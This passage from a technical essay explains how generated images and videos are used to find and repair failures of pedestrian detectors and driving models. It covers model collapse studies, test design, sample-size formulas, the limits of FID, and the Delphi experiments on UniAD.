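| Real plus a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Generated images added to equalise the groups | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Real first, then generated | 59.6% | – |
| Generated first, then real | 72.6% | 89.2% |

Adding a balanced generated set to the real images did no better than using the generated set alone. Networks trained on a mixture focused on malformed, three-toed paws in some generated pictures. Training on real images last gave the best result, perhaps partly because the final stage adapts the network to real images in general, so that result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the redrawing test. The final stage can also bring back the original bias, since the real images still contain it.

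Artefacts seem to do more harm when classes differ only in fine detail. In the experiment described earlier, even light processing by the generator lowered accuracy on aircraft, but on ImageNet, accuracy fell significantly only when Geng and colleagues processed images fairly heavily. The aircraft result is probably more relevant to half-hidden pedestrians, because the visible part may be only a shoulder or a strip of leg a few pixels wide.

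### Scenes that can't happen or never do

A generated pedestrian may have the right label but hover slightly above the road. Training on images like this weakens cues that are useful in real traffic. Suppose feet touch the ground in 99% of real images of pedestrians but in only 30% of images of people on posters or in reflections. Hovering feet are then 70 times as common among posters and reflections as among pedestrians. If engineers add 10,000 hovering pedestrians to 100,000 real ones, this ratio falls to 7, and hovering feet become weaker evidence that a figure is a poster or reflection.

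A pedestrian detector trained on generated images that break physical rules may learn to mistake pictures of people for real people, which would show up as more false alarms on posters. Editing a real photograph, for example by placing a van in front of a pedestrian, avoids most of this problem because the person, road and light stay unchanged. Reviewers should still accept unusual scenes that are physically possible, such as two people carrying a sofa across the road.

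Other scenes are possible but never occur in deployment. If all the cameras sit behind a windscreen, repairing a failure that occurs only when the camera looks straight down has no direct benefit. The deployment share $\pi$ in the earlier formula for acceptable side effects, $c\pi g/(1-\pi)$, is then zero, so any rise in misses elsewhere makes the repair a net loss. Misses on generated images will fall while those on real images stay the same, which may explain part of VIAT's much larger gain on rendered views. Engineers can avoid this by restricting the search to the camera positions, places and lighting that occur in deployment.

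Developers shouldn't discard every generated failure that is missing from their records. If 10,000 independent real images of half-hidden pedestrians contain no example of some situation, it could still occur in as many as about 3 in 10,000 such images, at 95% confidence. That may be often enough to matter if failing to detect the pedestrian is likely to be fatal. Training on conditions that never occur can also help indirectly. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, training on views from 20° to either side improved a robot policy whose own camera never moved.

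### Failures the generator can't produce

If the generator can't produce some kind of failure, the detector may pass every generated test and still miss people in deployment. To check for this, engineers can search the generated images for the closest matches to each real failure. If a group of real failures has no close match, the generator probably can't produce that kind.

Even a few real examples can make generated data more useful. *From Majority to Minority* (2024) uses diffusion models to generate images of skin disease on skin types scarce in the training data. The generated images improved the classifier significantly when the training set included a few reference images of those skin types, and less when it contained only 1,228 images of light skin. Generating images from text prompts alone also worked less well than starting from an existing image, presumably because a prompt can't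 describe exactly how a disease looks on darker skin.

But a generator fitted to very few images can make matters worse. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026), adding GAN-generated images increased a classifier's bias when the rarest classes had too few real images. The threshold seemed to lie between 20 and 50 images per class, though it may differ in other domains. The 200 real images of half-hidden pedestrians are well above this range as a group, but there may be only one image of a particular rare obstruction, or none. For those cases, engineers need either more real examples or a generator with relevant pretraining.

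### Changes after the data was made

Generated images can also go out of date. If a city allows more vans to park beside crossings, half-hidden pedestrians might rise from 1% to 3% of all pedestrians. With 10,000 generated images in the training set, their correct importance weight would rise from 0.11 to 0.32. A new camera could change the colours and sharpness of every image without changing the traffic. A new rule that counts scooter riders as pedestrians would make some old labels wrong in both generated and real images.

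To detect a change in the inputs, engineers can train a classifier to distinguish this month's deployment images from those from the month when they generated the data. Accuracy well above 50% on held-out images means the images have changed, though the change may only be seasonal. A new labelling rule doesn't change the images, so engineers need newly labelled examples to measure its effect on the error rate.

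If engineers keep the prompts, masks and scene descriptions as well as the finished images, they can produce the same situations with the new camera's properties or apply the new labels. They also need to repeat the search for failures under the new conditions.

### Refitting the generator in every round

When engineers repeat the loop, they can retrain only the detector. If they also refit the generator to its own output, small errors build up.

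A bell-shaped distribution is the simplest example. Draw $n = 100$ values from it, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 values from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which on average is too small by a factor of $1 - 1/n$. After $t$ rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)^t \sigma_0^2,$$

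so after 100 rounds about 37% of the variance remains. Rare values disappear much faster. Originally, 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. With 37% of the variance and the same mean, only 0.1% lie that far out.

Most runs are worse than this average, because a few runs with a large variance pull it up. The median after 100 rounds is about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 100% in every round, but the median still falls to about 36%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore proposes defining collapse by the probability of ending up far from the true distribution. Developers of large models usually carry out only one such run, so an average over many is of little use to them.

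Refitting only to failures shifts the distribution much more quickly. Suppose the detector fails on every value above two standard deviations. The mean of those values is

$$\frac{\varphi(2)}{1-\Phi(2)} = \frac{0.0540}{0.0228} \approx 2.37,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the share of values below a given point. A generator refitted to the failures has a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of 0.34 after a single round. About 87% of its output now lies in the failure region, compared with 2.3% before, so it may look like a great success. But it almost never produces values below 1, which make up 84% of the real distribution. It also underrepresents the most extreme failures. Values above 3.5 make up 1% of real failures but only 0.04% of its output.

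If retraining fixes these failures and the next search again selects the top 2.3% of the generator's output, the mean moves to 3.18. Only about one in 1,300 real values is higher. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also cites evidence that biased selection speeds up collapse. Keeping the original generator and filtering its output in each round is safer. If the generator must be refit, using a mixture of 90% original data and 10% failures moves the mean by only 0.24.

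### The dispute over model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse as a process in which a model's output degrades the training data of later models. In early collapse, the models lose the tails of the distribution, where rare cases lie. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The paper also proves that for bell curves fitted with the unbiased formula, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1.

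Rare cases can disappear even if the generator reproduces its training sample perfectly. Suppose each round uses 10,000 images, and one kind of obstruction appears in one image out of 10,000 on average. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Once that kind of obstruction is missing, the generator can't bring it back, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

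Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on real text and then trained each later model on text generated by the previous one. Performance on real text declined, and later models produced more of the sequences that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced. Performance declined only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

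Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that earlier experiments mostly discarded the old data after each round of training, whereas in practice data accumulate. They trained sequences of small language models on simple stories, either replacing the old data with each new dataset or adding the new data to the old. Error on held-out stories rose when data were replaced, and stayed the same or fell when they accumulated. A diffusion model for molecular shapes gave similar results.

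Their analysis of linear models shows why. If each round replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error $e$, which comes to $100e$ after 100 rounds. If data accumulate, the new examples in round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the pool, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks to $e/i^2$. The total,

$$e\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots\right),$$

never exceeds about $1.65e$. Keeping the old data matters more than having a larger dataset. If each round replaces everything with a larger, fully synthetic set, the contributions shrink only as $e/i$, and the total reaches $5.2e$ after 100 rounds and continues to grow.

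Accumulation worked less well for VAEs trained on photographs of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses and accessories. That loss matters for repairing rare failures, because the obstructions that cause them may be details of this kind.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, then argued that mixing in real data isn't enough either. They studied regression models trained on a fixed share $p$ of synthetic data, whose labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. As the dataset grows, the usual errors from limited data shrink, but an extra error of roughly

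$$\zeta \approx p^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$$

remains, where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$ measures how far the two rules differ. More data then stops helping, even if only 1% of it is synthetic. Weighting doesn't solve this unless the weight of the synthetic data falls towards zero. They found the same pattern in experiments with small image networks and GPT-2 language models.

"Collapse" is a strong word for this effect when $p$ is small. When $p$ is 1%, the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone. Generated images make up 9% of all pedestrians in the detector's training set, so by the same formula the remaining error is 0.8% of the synthetic-only error. But they make up 98% of half-hidden pedestrians, which raises the figure to 96%. These are only rough guides because the detector isn't a linear regression model. Still, an error that is negligible overall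 may be large in the subset that engineers are trying to repair.

The result also fits the earlier formula for combining real and surrogate measurements. In that example, the best weight for the surrogate data was 33% with 200 real measurements, and it would be about 0.5% with 20,000. Imperfect generated data can be very useful when real data is scarce, but it can also limit accuracy if its share stays fixed as more real data arrives.

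Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 publications and found eight definitions. In one experiment with generated faces, data accumulated, but a measure of error still doubled by the fifth round before levelling off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid several catastrophic scenarios but should take the loss of rare cases seriously. Schaeffer also co-wrote the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so this conclusion isn't independent.

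By 2026, researchers agreed more about the conditions for collapse than about how serious it is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and recommends keeping and accumulating real data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution stayed stable when 90% of each round's training data was fresh and real. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, which is a stricter standard than bounded error.

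A team that refits its generator should therefore keep all the original images and count how often rare obstructions appear in each new version's output, because an average quality score could stay almost the same while those obstructions disappear. If the generator never changes, this kind of drift can't occur, but the limit described by Dohmatob and colleagues still applies to the detector.

### Generating data closer to deployment

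Real training data also differs from deployment conditions, and generated examples can reduce the difference. For example, they can raise the share of half-hidden pedestrians to its level in deployment.

Medical images provide evidence of this on real patients. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) adds 40,000 generated images, balanced by sex and age, to a disease classifier's real training images. It tests the classifier on held-out real images from ten groups of patients and scores it by the correlation between its predictions and the correct labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing.

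| Training images | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| Balanced subset of the real ones | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| All real plus 40,000 generated | 0.852 | 0.33 |

Balancing the real images by discarding some of them helped the worst group a little but lowered the mean. Adding generated images improved both, although 0.33 is still a poor score. Adding the same 40,000 generated images to only 500 real ones lowered performance. Generated images then made up 99% of the training data, compared with 41% in the successful case, so the unweighted mixture largely reproduced the generator's errors.

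A few examples from deployment can also help steer a generator toward what the training data lacks. *Vision Model Diagnosis and Improvement Via Large Pretrained Models* (Wang, 2024) describes one such method, DoGE (Domain Gap Embeddings). It represents the difference between training and target images in a latent space and uses this to guide a diffusion model, without the need to describe the difference in words or fine-tune the generator. Wang tested it on shifts such as from photographs to paintings and from video game streets to real ones, and reports better performance across several tasks.

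In its simplest form, the idea is to subtract the average embedding of the training images from that of the target images and add the difference to the embedding $z$ of each image to be changed:

$$z' = z + c\,(\bar z_{\text{target}} - \bar z_{\text{train}}).$$

The factor $c$ sets the strength of the change. If a city installs new cameras, 50 frames from them might be enough to estimate the average shift in colour and sharpness. The random error of an average over 50 frames is about a seventh of the variation between individual frames. The generator could then apply this shift to images of half-hidden pedestrians, a case the new cameras haven't yet recorded.

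An average difference can miss rare changes. If one deployment image in 1,000 shows a new kind of obstruction, 50 random frames will probably contain no example of it. If one frame does contain it, that frame contributes only a fiftieth of the average. The method is therefore better suited to changes that affect most images than to finding new rare failures. The difference also depends on which frames are chosen. If all 50 come from a rainy afternoon, it will include wet roads and grey skies, and the generated pedestrians will match that afternoon better than the rest of the year.

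## Testing whether the retrained model improved on real cases

Suppose retraining cuts the detector's miss rate on generated half-hidden pedestrians from 40% to 5%, and none of the test images were in the training set. The detector has learned something that carries over to new images from the same generator. It may have learned to recognise partly hidden people, but it may also have learned the generator's texture or labelling mistakes, which the training and test images share. With Defuse, accuracy on generated failures rose sharply while errors on real traffic signs increased.

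The theorem of Odunlami and colleagues implies that testing on more generated images can't by itself rule out errors on real cases that the generator never produces.

### Three sets of real images

A sound test needs real half-hidden pedestrians, real ordinary pedestrians, and real examples of failures that nobody tried to repair.

The half-hidden pedestrians in the test set should come from drives that were not used to train the model, write prompts, run the search or choose $\lambda$. Splitting individual frames at random isn't enough, because neighbouring frames show the same person behind the same van.

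Engineers should also include every half-hidden pedestrian from these drives, whether or not the old detector found them. If they collect only the old detector's misses, the old detector scores zero and almost any other detector looks better. In the experiment with two ResNets described earlier, the second network differed only in its random start, yet it got 22% of the first network's errors right.

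The ordinary images show side effects of retraining, and they should include vans with nobody behind them. A detector reports a person when its score passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false alarms, even if the detector has learned nothing. A fair comparison therefore sets both detectors to the same false alarm rate before counting misses. Face recognition has a similar convention. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports how many genuine matches a system rejects when its threshold accepts 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 false ones.

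Checking failures that the retraining did not target helps explain a gain. If the retraining targeted half-hidden pedestrians but misses of wheelchair users fall just as much, the cause is probably something general, such as longer training. If the model misses more wheelchair users than before, the retraining has fixed one weakness and made another worse.

### Controls

Even if the retrained model does improve on real cases, the search for failures may have had little to do with it. The table lists the runs needed to find out, with invented miss rates on real half-hidden pedestrians. Every retraining run has the same number of training steps, and the last four add the same number of images.

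| Training run | What it isolates | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | Starting point | 40% |
| Original data, trained for longer | Extra training time | 38% |
| The 200 real rare images, weighted up | More emphasis on known cases | 34% |
| Plain masks or crops | Partial visibility of any kind | 28% |
| Undirected generated images | Generated data without the search | 26% |
| Generated failures | The full method | 20% |
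| Retrieved real images | Whether generation was necessary | 18% |

In this example, the full method cuts misses by 20 points, but plain masks alone cut them by 12, and the search adds only 6 points to the reduction from undirected images. A team that ran only the first and sixth rows would credit the search with all 20 points. Retrieved images do slightly better than generated failures here, and they did much better in the aircraft experiment.

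Engineers should repeat each run with several random starts and tune all runs, including their mixing weights, with equal care. Otherwise the method may beat the control only because it was tuned better.

### How many real cases the test needs

The size of the test set depends on two probabilities. The significance level, here 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The power, here 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. If each detector has its own independent sample, and the true miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, each sample needs

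$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

| Difference to detect | Cases per model |
|---|---|
| Half-hidden misses fall from 40% to 20% | 82 |
| Half-hidden misses fall from 40% to 30% | 356 |
| Undirected images give 26%, generated failures 20% | about 770 |
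| Ordinary misses rise from 5.0% to 5.2% | about 190,000 |

A large repair is therefore easy to confirm, though finding 164 half-hidden pedestrians for the two samples means looking through about 16,400 pedestrians in ordinary footage. Showing that the search contributed to the repair takes over nine times as many cases, and detecting the rise in ordinary misses that would cancel the repair takes over 2,000 times as many. A small team can therefore confirm the benefit but overlook an equally large harm.

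These numbers assume independent cases. Ten frames of one pedestrian provide little more information than one frame.

### Testing both models on the same images

Running both detectors on the same images reduces these numbers, because an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Only images on which the detectors disagree show a difference between them. Let $b$ be the share of pedestrians that the old detector misses and the new one finds, and $c$ the share for which the reverse is true. The miss rate falls by $b-c$, and the test needs

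$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right]^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

images in total.

Suppose that, among all half-hidden pedestrians, the new detector finds 25% that the old one missed and misses 5% that the old one found. The miss rate still falls from 40% to 20%, but the test now needs 57 images instead of two sets of 82. In a typical result, the new detector corrects 14 of the old one's misses and adds 3 of its own. If the detectors were equally good, each of these 17 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

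The saving is larger for ordinary pedestrians. If the detectors disagree on only 1% of them, with 0.6% newly missed and 0.4% newly found, about 19,600 images are enough to detect the rise in the miss rate from 5.0% to 5.2%. If they disagree on 4%, the test needs about 78,000 images. Fine-tuning the old detector usually changes fewer answers than training a new one from scratch, which makes side effects easier to measure.

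The miss rate on ordinary pedestrians may have risen even if the test finds no significant rise. If the two detectors disagree on 1% of 10,000 ordinary pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for the change in miss rate extends about 0.2 percentage points either way. Even if both detectors missed the same number, the true rate could have risen almost enough to cancel the repair. Engineers should therefore check that the upper end of the interval is below the largest rise they can accept.

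Scores such as average precision can't be split into separate hits and misses in this way. For a similar score, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, resample the test images with replacement 10,000 times and recalculate the score each time. They use the same resamples for every model, which preserves the advantage of testing on shared images. For video, resampling whole clips would be better.

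### Checks on the generated data

Engineers can compare generated and real images before retraining. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark exists for deciding whether synthetic data is representative, and that datasets with similar summary statistics can have quite different distributions.

The most common measure for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained network converts every image into a list of features. FID then compares the average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ (how the features vary together) of real and generated images:

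$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better, but FID hardly changes when rare cases are missing. For example, suppose FID is computed on a single feature with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and half-hidden pedestrians make up 0.2% of the data, with a mean 5 units from that of the rest. A generator that omits these pedestrians completely has an FID of about 0.0007. A generator that includes them but shifts every image by a barely noticeable 0.1 units has an FID of 0.01, about 14 times as high.

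FID can also mislead about ordinary images. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced the ImageNet training set with images from various generators, trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on real photographs. They also trained one on reconstructions, which the generator VQ-VAE-2 made by encoding and decoding the real photographs.

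| Training images | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.47 | 73.09% |
| VQ-VAE-2 reconstructions | 8.69 | 69.90% |
| VQ-VAE-2 samples | 38.05 | 54.83% |
| BigGAN-deep, setting with best FID | 7.42 | 39.07% |
| BigGAN-deep, setting with best accuracy | 11.78 | 42.65% |

The reconstructions looked almost identical to the originals, yet they had a worse FID than images from a GAN that produced a far less accurate classifier. Across settings of BigGAN-deep, the correlation between FID and accuracy was only 0.16, whereas a useful measure would have a strongly negative correlation with accuracy. FID is also biased for small samples, so computing it for the half-hidden pedestrians alone isn't a reliable alternative.

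Another check is a two-sample test, which uses the classifier described earlier to tell generated images from real ones. High accuracy may reflect only a harmless trace in the generated images, but accuracy near 50% can also mislead. If the generator's only fault is that it never draws half-hidden pedestrians, even a perfect classifier reaches just 50.1%, because 99.8% of real images can't be distinguished from generated ones. The test should therefore compare generated half-hidden pedestrians with real ones, and the labels need a separate check because the test doesn't cover them.

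A handful of real images may be enough to choose between several generated datasets. *SynQuE* (2025) compares synthetic datasets with 30 unlabelled real examples. Its distance measures correlated moderately to strongly with performance on real tasks, but the best of them worked less well for image classification.

Ravuri and Vinyals use the accuracy column in the table above as a check, which they call the classification accuracy score. It tests labels and images together and can reveal gaps in individual classes. For example, the classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised no real photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

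This score has weaknesses too. A generator that copies its training images gets the same score as real data but adds nothing. *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022) points out that the score can also be high when the generator covers the real distribution but also produces much that falls outside it. Training on real data and testing on generated data has the opposite weakness, since a generator that produces only a few easy kinds of example does well. This reverse test is useless for generated failures, because selecting images that a model gets wrong guarantees a low score.

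More importantly, replacing real images is a different task from adding to them. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set, the largest gain in top-5 accuracy (the share of photographs whose correct class is among the classifier's five best guesses) was about 0.2%. It came from BigGAN-deep settings that produced images with little variety, which had done badly as replacements. VQ-VAE-2's images, which had been better replacements, lowered accuracy. So none of these checks can substitute for retraining the detector and testing it on real cases.

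### Synthetic tests for very small groups

Sometimes there are too few real cases even for a paired test. With eight half-hidden wheelchair users, one more miss changes the measured rate by 12.5 points. In this situation, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose generating the test set. Their method, 3S-Testing, is mainly for tables, such as patient records:

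1. Fit a generator to the real test set, including its large groups.
2. Generate many examples of each small group.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on them.
4. Repeat with several generators trained from different random starts, and use the spread of the results as an uncertainty interval.

The generator fills in a small group with patterns from the whole test set, which again reduces random error but adds systematic error. To measure the net effect, van Breugel and colleagues compared the estimates with accuracy on a much larger set of real people. For groups defined by two attributes, such as race and age, the estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points with synthetic data and 20.3 with the original test set alone.

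That is a substantial improvement, but an error of 12 points is still too large to confirm most repairs. The generator also borrows patterns from larger groups, so if a model fails on a small group because that group is different, the generator may remove the difference that causes the failure.

The appendices to *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* describe further limits. The method offers no gain for groups that already have many real cases. With fewer than ten real cases, the uncertainty intervals span 10 to 20 points, and the appendices recommend collecting more data. Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of generator. In a test with five racial groups, the preferred generator was off by 0.3 to 3 points for four of them, while two other types were off by 16 to 38 points. For the fifth group, the second-largest, the preferred generator was off by 17.6 points, but its results barely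 varied between runs, so a narrow interval based on that variation would have missed the true value.

### Whether synthetic scores predict real ones

For images, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested 24 face recognition models on 12 synthetic datasets and 7 real ones. They scored how well each synthetic set reproduced the models' ranking on real data, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The two best sets averaged 0.87, about as high as the agreement between real sets. The two sets designed specifically for testing came last, and the worst averaged −0.52. Sets with a very high FID reproduced the ranking poorly, but a low FID didn't guarantee that a set would reproduce it well.

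Zhi and colleagues found one success and one failure in images from drones. In a test on road debris, four models kept the same order on 200 synthetic images as on 76 real ones, although all scored lower on the synthetic images and only the top model's lead was statistically clear. In a test on traffic, with different models and another generator, the best detector on real images came last:

| Detector | Average precision, real | Average precision, synthetic |
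|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 |

Zhi and colleagues did not calculate the uncertainty in this case, and Faster R-CNN's lead of 1.3 points on real images may be partly chance. But its deficit of nearly 13 points on synthetic images did not appear on real ones. The synthetic images also contained too few small objects. In the synthetic water rescue scenes, only 0.35% of labelled objects were as small as the smallest quarter of those in real scenes. They don't claim that this caused the reversal, but a test with so few small objects would be a poor guide to how well a model finds distant pedestrians.

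No fixed correction can convert a synthetic score into a real one, because synthetic cases can be either harder or easier than real ones. In *What's in Common?* (2025), models that reason about several images generally scored lower on synthetic scenes than on real ones. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), search systems generally scored higher on synthetic queries, and the tests favoured systems based on the language model that had generated the queries. *SciCoQA* (2026), which tests whether models can find mismatches between scientific papers and their code, found a correlation of 0.94 between synthetic and real results but still recommends using real cases to measure absolute performance.

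High correlations like this one come from comparing models of very different quality. A test that reliably ranks a strong model above a weak one may still miss a small difference between two versions of the same detector. The repaired detector has also trained on generated images, which may give it an advantage over the old version. But none of the models in the road debris test had trained on the synthetic images.

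Synthetic tests are more useful for finding remaining weaknesses. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) recommends them for changing one condition at a time, such as the weather or lighting. De Silva and colleagues use a version that needs no new labels. If an edit preserves what an image shows, the model's answer should stay the same, so any change counts as a failure. However, *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) warns that a model's behaviour in synthetic fog or snow may not predict its behaviour in real fog or snow.

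A team that must use synthetic images to test a retrained detector should at least make them with a different generator from the one that made the training data. The team can check the test by running it on earlier versions of the detector whose real miss rates it knows, including one retrained on generated images. If the test shows improvement between versions where the real miss rate rose, or the reverse, the team has no reason to trust its result for the new version.

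## Generated failures in driving and robotics

Whether a self-driving car hits a pedestrian half hidden by a van depends on how both move over the next few seconds, and each movement changes what the car's cameras record next. A single image can't capture this, so engineers need a world model to generate the changing scene. The target model is often a policy that plans a path or moves a robot arm.

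Labels are harder to obtain for a driving or robot policy than for an object detector. A person can look at an image and mark each object's class and bounding box, but a video of a crash doesn't show the safe action the policy should have taken.

### Conditioning on actions, layout and text

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, says it can control its world model through driving actions, scene layouts and language (Waymo, 2026). Two research systems, one for cars and one for robots, show how such controls work.

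The first is Delphi, a diffusion model that generates driving videos from layouts and text (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Unleashing Generalization of End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Controllable Long Video Generation*). Each frame has a layout, a plan of the scene from above, which Delphi projects into the view of each camera on the car. The layout shows every road user as a box with a position, a heading, a short description and an identity number that stays the same from frame to frame, and it marks the road with coloured lines. An encoder turns all this into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers feed them into the network so that each patch of the image can draw on the relevant parts of the layout. A caption for the whole scene enters the network in the same way.

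Actions are the main control in *FailureGen*, the robot method mentioned at the start. For a robot with two arms, each time step has 20 numbers, ten for each gripper: three for its movement, six for its rotation and one for how far it is open. The movement numbers describe the change since the previous step, so the same recorded motion can start from a different position.

An engineer who specifies a layout decides in advance where every road user will be, and the layout's boxes also serve as labels. When the engineer specifies only the robot's actions, the world model predicts the rest, so the outcome isn't known until the video has been generated.

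### How errors accumulate in closed-loop use

If the actions are fixed in advance, the world model draws a whole clip of $H$ future frames from

$$p(o_{1:H} \mid o_0,\, a_{0:H-1},\, c),$$

where $o_0$ is a real first frame, $a_{0:H-1}$ are the actions and $c$ is the text. This is open-loop use. In closed-loop use, the policy $\pi$ picks each action after receiving the latest generated frame $\hat o_t$:

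$$a_t = \pi(\hat o_t), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid \hat o_{0:t},\, a_{0:t},\, c).$$

Suppose the world model drops the half-hidden pedestrian from frame 12. The policy doesn't brake, so by frame 13 the simulated car is closer to the van and moving faster than it would have been on a real street. The model generates later frames from that position. The simulated drive may end without a collision only because the model dropped the pedestrian.

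A rough bound shows how quickly this can get out of hand. If each frame adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the error after $T$ frames is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

For 40 frames, this is about $10\varepsilon$ when $L = 0.9$, $40\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$ and $443\varepsilon$ when $L = 1.1$. Errors can accumulate in generated video even with fixed actions if each frame depends on the one before. In a closed loop, $L$ also depends on the policy. A policy that steers back to the middle of its lane shrinks position errors, while one that overreacts to a small shift makes them grow.

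Waymo acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable. Delphi's score on a video version of FID worsened from 113.5 for 8-frame clips to 275.6 for 40-frame clips. Scores for different lengths may not be strictly comparable, but the earlier generators that Ma and colleagues compared with Delphi failed at 40 frames.

A world model may also respond wrongly to bad actions, because recordings of ordinary driving contain few of them. It might show other cars making way when real drivers would have had no time to react. Researchers have begun to test robot world models for a similar error. *FailureGen* cites MiraBench, a 2026 benchmark that measures "optimism bias" as well as physical consistency and how closely the video follows the actions.

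### Delphi and a driving model's failures

Ma and colleagues used Delphi to repair UniAD, a network that receives images from a car's cameras and outputs a planned path. They trained Delphi only on the training part of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The loop has four steps:

1. Run UniAD on recorded scenes and collect those in which its planned path leads to a collision within three seconds.
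2. Ask a vision-language model why. A single question didn't produce useful answers, so they used several rounds. The first asked whether perception or planning was at fault, and later ones narrowed it down, for example to darkness, a large vehicle close by or an occlusion.
3. Use the resulting description to retrieve similar scenes from the training set.
4. Have a language model vary the captions of these scenes, changing the weather, the time of day or the colour of the cars. Generate a video for each new caption and fine-tune UniAD on the videos together with the full training set.

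The full training set in step 4 was necessary. When fine-tuned on the generated failures alone, UniAD did very well on the selected failures but worse on scenes it had previously handled.

The table shows the average collision rate on the real validation recordings. Panacea is an earlier generator whose videos last only eight frames.

| How scenes were chosen | Videos added | Using Delphi | Using Panacea |
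|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| At random | 14,065 | 0.29% | 0.35% |
| At random | 28,130 | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| By similarity to failures | 972 | 0.27% | 0.35% |

The directed videos did at least as well as 14 times as many random ones, which agrees with the results of *GenDataAgent* for still images. But directing the search didn't help when Panacea made the videos, perhaps because Panacea drew cars and pedestrians in places that didn't match the layout. Fine-tuning would then have paired good paths with the wrong scenes. Such mismatches could also explain why UniAD had a collision rate of 1.35% on Panacea's versions of the validation scenes but 0.29% on Delphi's, which was close to its rate on the real recordings.

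Ma and colleagues describe the gain as 25%, but a drop from 0.33% to 0.27% is 18%, and from 0.34%, the baseline in some of their other experiments, it is 21%. The gain is also based on a small number of collisions. The validation set has 150 scenes of about 40 frames each, or about 6,000 frames. Nearly all of the gain came from collisions within three seconds, which fell from 0.71% to 0.56%, or from roughly 43 frames to 34, and those nine frames may come from only a few situations. Fine-tuning on additional real data raised the average collision rate from 0.34% to 0.38%. More real data shouldn't make the model worse, so this increase is probably due to chance, and the gain from Delphi isn't much larger.

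Ma and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where the failures came from. According to the main text, every step used the training set, but according to the appendix, the search for failures used the validation set. If the appendix is right, the test scenes influenced the choice of training data and the result is somewhat optimistic. In a separate experiment, they deliberately used layouts and captions from validation scenes to generate 429 videos, and training on these reduced the rate to 0.26%. The generator never received the validation videos, but UniAD trained on the same traffic arrangements it faced in the test.

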